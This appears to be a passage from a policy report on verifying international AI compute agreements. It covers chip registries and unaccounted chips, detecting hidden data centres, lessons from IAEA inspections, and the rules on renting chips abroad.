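Creating the registry is the harder problem. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the registry to the itemized lists of nuclear material that countries must give the IAEA. She rates the feasibility of a similar list for AI hardware as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

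### Chips that are on no list

Unregistered chips undermine both calculations. Suppose that 3 percent of the world's chips, or 606,000, never entered the registry. Inspectors could examine every registered chip and find all of them in place without learning anything about the unregistered ones.

The survival figures also assume that every hidden stock has a 15 percent chance of being discovered each year, which may not be true. If half of the stocks have that chance and the other half have none, about 81 percent are still hidden after three years, rather than 61 percent.

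Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate how many chips could be missing from a registry. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, attributed another 1.12 million to China, and grouped the remaining 3.36 million under smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers facilities that house only 15 percent of the chips, although it was never meant to include smaller facilities.

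Smuggled chips would be part of this gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, most of which US officials could not locate today. The Chinese government may know where they are. If China joined an agreement and wanted it to work, it could order its companies to declare their smuggled chips, perhaps with a promise not to punish anyone. The resulting registry could be more complete than any list American investigators could compile. This approach would fail if the Chinese government wanted to hide some of the chips.

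Inspectors would then have to look for buildings. How visible a data center is depends on its size, mainly because of its cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | What an observer could see from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

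The 10 MW threshold for satellites comes from a single open study, whose image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centers in that study. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

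A cheat could also split the chips among many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that about 235,000 existing sites in the United States could each hide a group of 16 chips within their normal electricity use. But a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such groups, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The formula for random checks gives about 5,400 inspections in total, so the 95 percent figure appears to cover around two years of inspections.

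Finding one group of 16 chips would give investigators people to question and equipment to trace, though it would not reveal the other 129 groups. The difficulty is legal, because inspectors would need the right to enter any of 235,000 factories, offices and other private sites in a country that might be hiding something in one of them.

### Do the export figures carry over?

A government could probably hide chips better than smugglers do. Smugglers depend on sellers, banks and freight companies that they do not control, and most of the evidence in the known cases came from those dealings. A government that hides chips already on its territory does not need to buy or ship anything, so there may be no invoice or customs form to find. It can also put the chips on a military base, power them from its own plant so that no utility sees the demand, and imprison anyone who reveals them.

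A government can also refuse inspectors entry, as it already can with BIS's end-use checks. Some countries can make their own AI chips. American export records would not show chips that a Chinese factory made for a Chinese customer, so an agreement would have to put inspectors in those factories too.

But an agreement could also give inspectors powers that export officers lack, such as visiting sites at short notice, including undeclared ones. Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, would treat a refused visit as a sign of guilt, so a refusal would mean more than an unverified rating does now. Inspections need no new technology, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

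The small number of chip makers also makes verification easier. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could register each new chip before it was sold, whereas BIS usually starts looking only after export.

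A secret training program would also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. MIRI argues that a network spread over tens of thousands of small sites would need technicians to visit each one, and that some of them would inevitably report it. This is plausible for a network of that size but less convincing for a single site with a few dozen vetted employees. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed.

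Nuclear arms control is the best evidence that strong inspection rights make a difference. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest inspection systems for three kinds of treaty have had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems missed major violations. As with smuggling statistics, a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in this record. But a successful secret weapons program would probably have become visible over the several decades that have passed.

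The history of the IAEA also shows that the most important right for inspectors is to look beyond what countries declare. Its inspectors used to concentrate on the sites and material that countries had declared. After the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some of those countries, the agency began a program in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to a stronger standard agreement in 1997. An AI agreement that let inspectors visit only registered data centers would repeat the earlier mistake. Outside help would matter too, because the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspections.

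The export figures therefore probably understate how often inspectors would detect diversion of chips made after an agreement begins, if those chips are registered at the factory. They may overstate detection of chips that a government already holds and chooses not to declare, because these would leave fewer traces. The agreement's success would depend largely on how complete the first count of existing chips was. Any hidden chips would matter less over time as they wore out and became outdated, unless better algorithms made them more useful faster than they aged.

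### Renting chips abroad

Someone can also break a limit by renting chips over the internet, without hiding or moving any. The registry would be correct and every chip would be in its declared place, but a forbidden customer would be using them.

Until recently, American export rules generally let a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips rent them in Malaysia. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

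The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 narrows this gap. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such places, including China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Some companies have 90 days to comply with parts of the rule.

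The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS also uses to decide which chips need a license. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. The six Chinese models that appear to have started on Blackwell chips would each have needed at least 500 of them, and a Blackwell chip scores more than twice as much as an H100. Renting 500 Blackwell chips for a Chinese developer would now exceed the limit. The 16 H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University could use remotely would be far below it.

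A customer who stayed just under the limit could still exceed the strictest ban among the proposed agreements. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a year, ten times that ban's threshold. If BIS applies the limit to each data center separately, a customer could also rent from several, although training one model across distant sites is less efficient.

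The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese company could rent through a front company in Singapore, and, as at Megaspeed, the front company's records might not show who controlled it.

Nobody can say how often such rentals would be detected. Most of them were legal until November 2026, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. End-use checks and pings would not reveal these rentals, because the chips would be where they should be.

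Only two of the eight proposed agreements in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The others rely more on checking what the chips do, which would make the customer's identity less important if it worked. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power use alone is weak evidence of how much computing has taken place, so electricity readings will not be enough. Shavit's chip records would be stronger evidence because they would reveal a forbidden training run no matter who had rented the chips. But the customer would usually have the training data needed to explain those records, rather than the data center, so cloud companies would have to require access to that data as a condition of renting.
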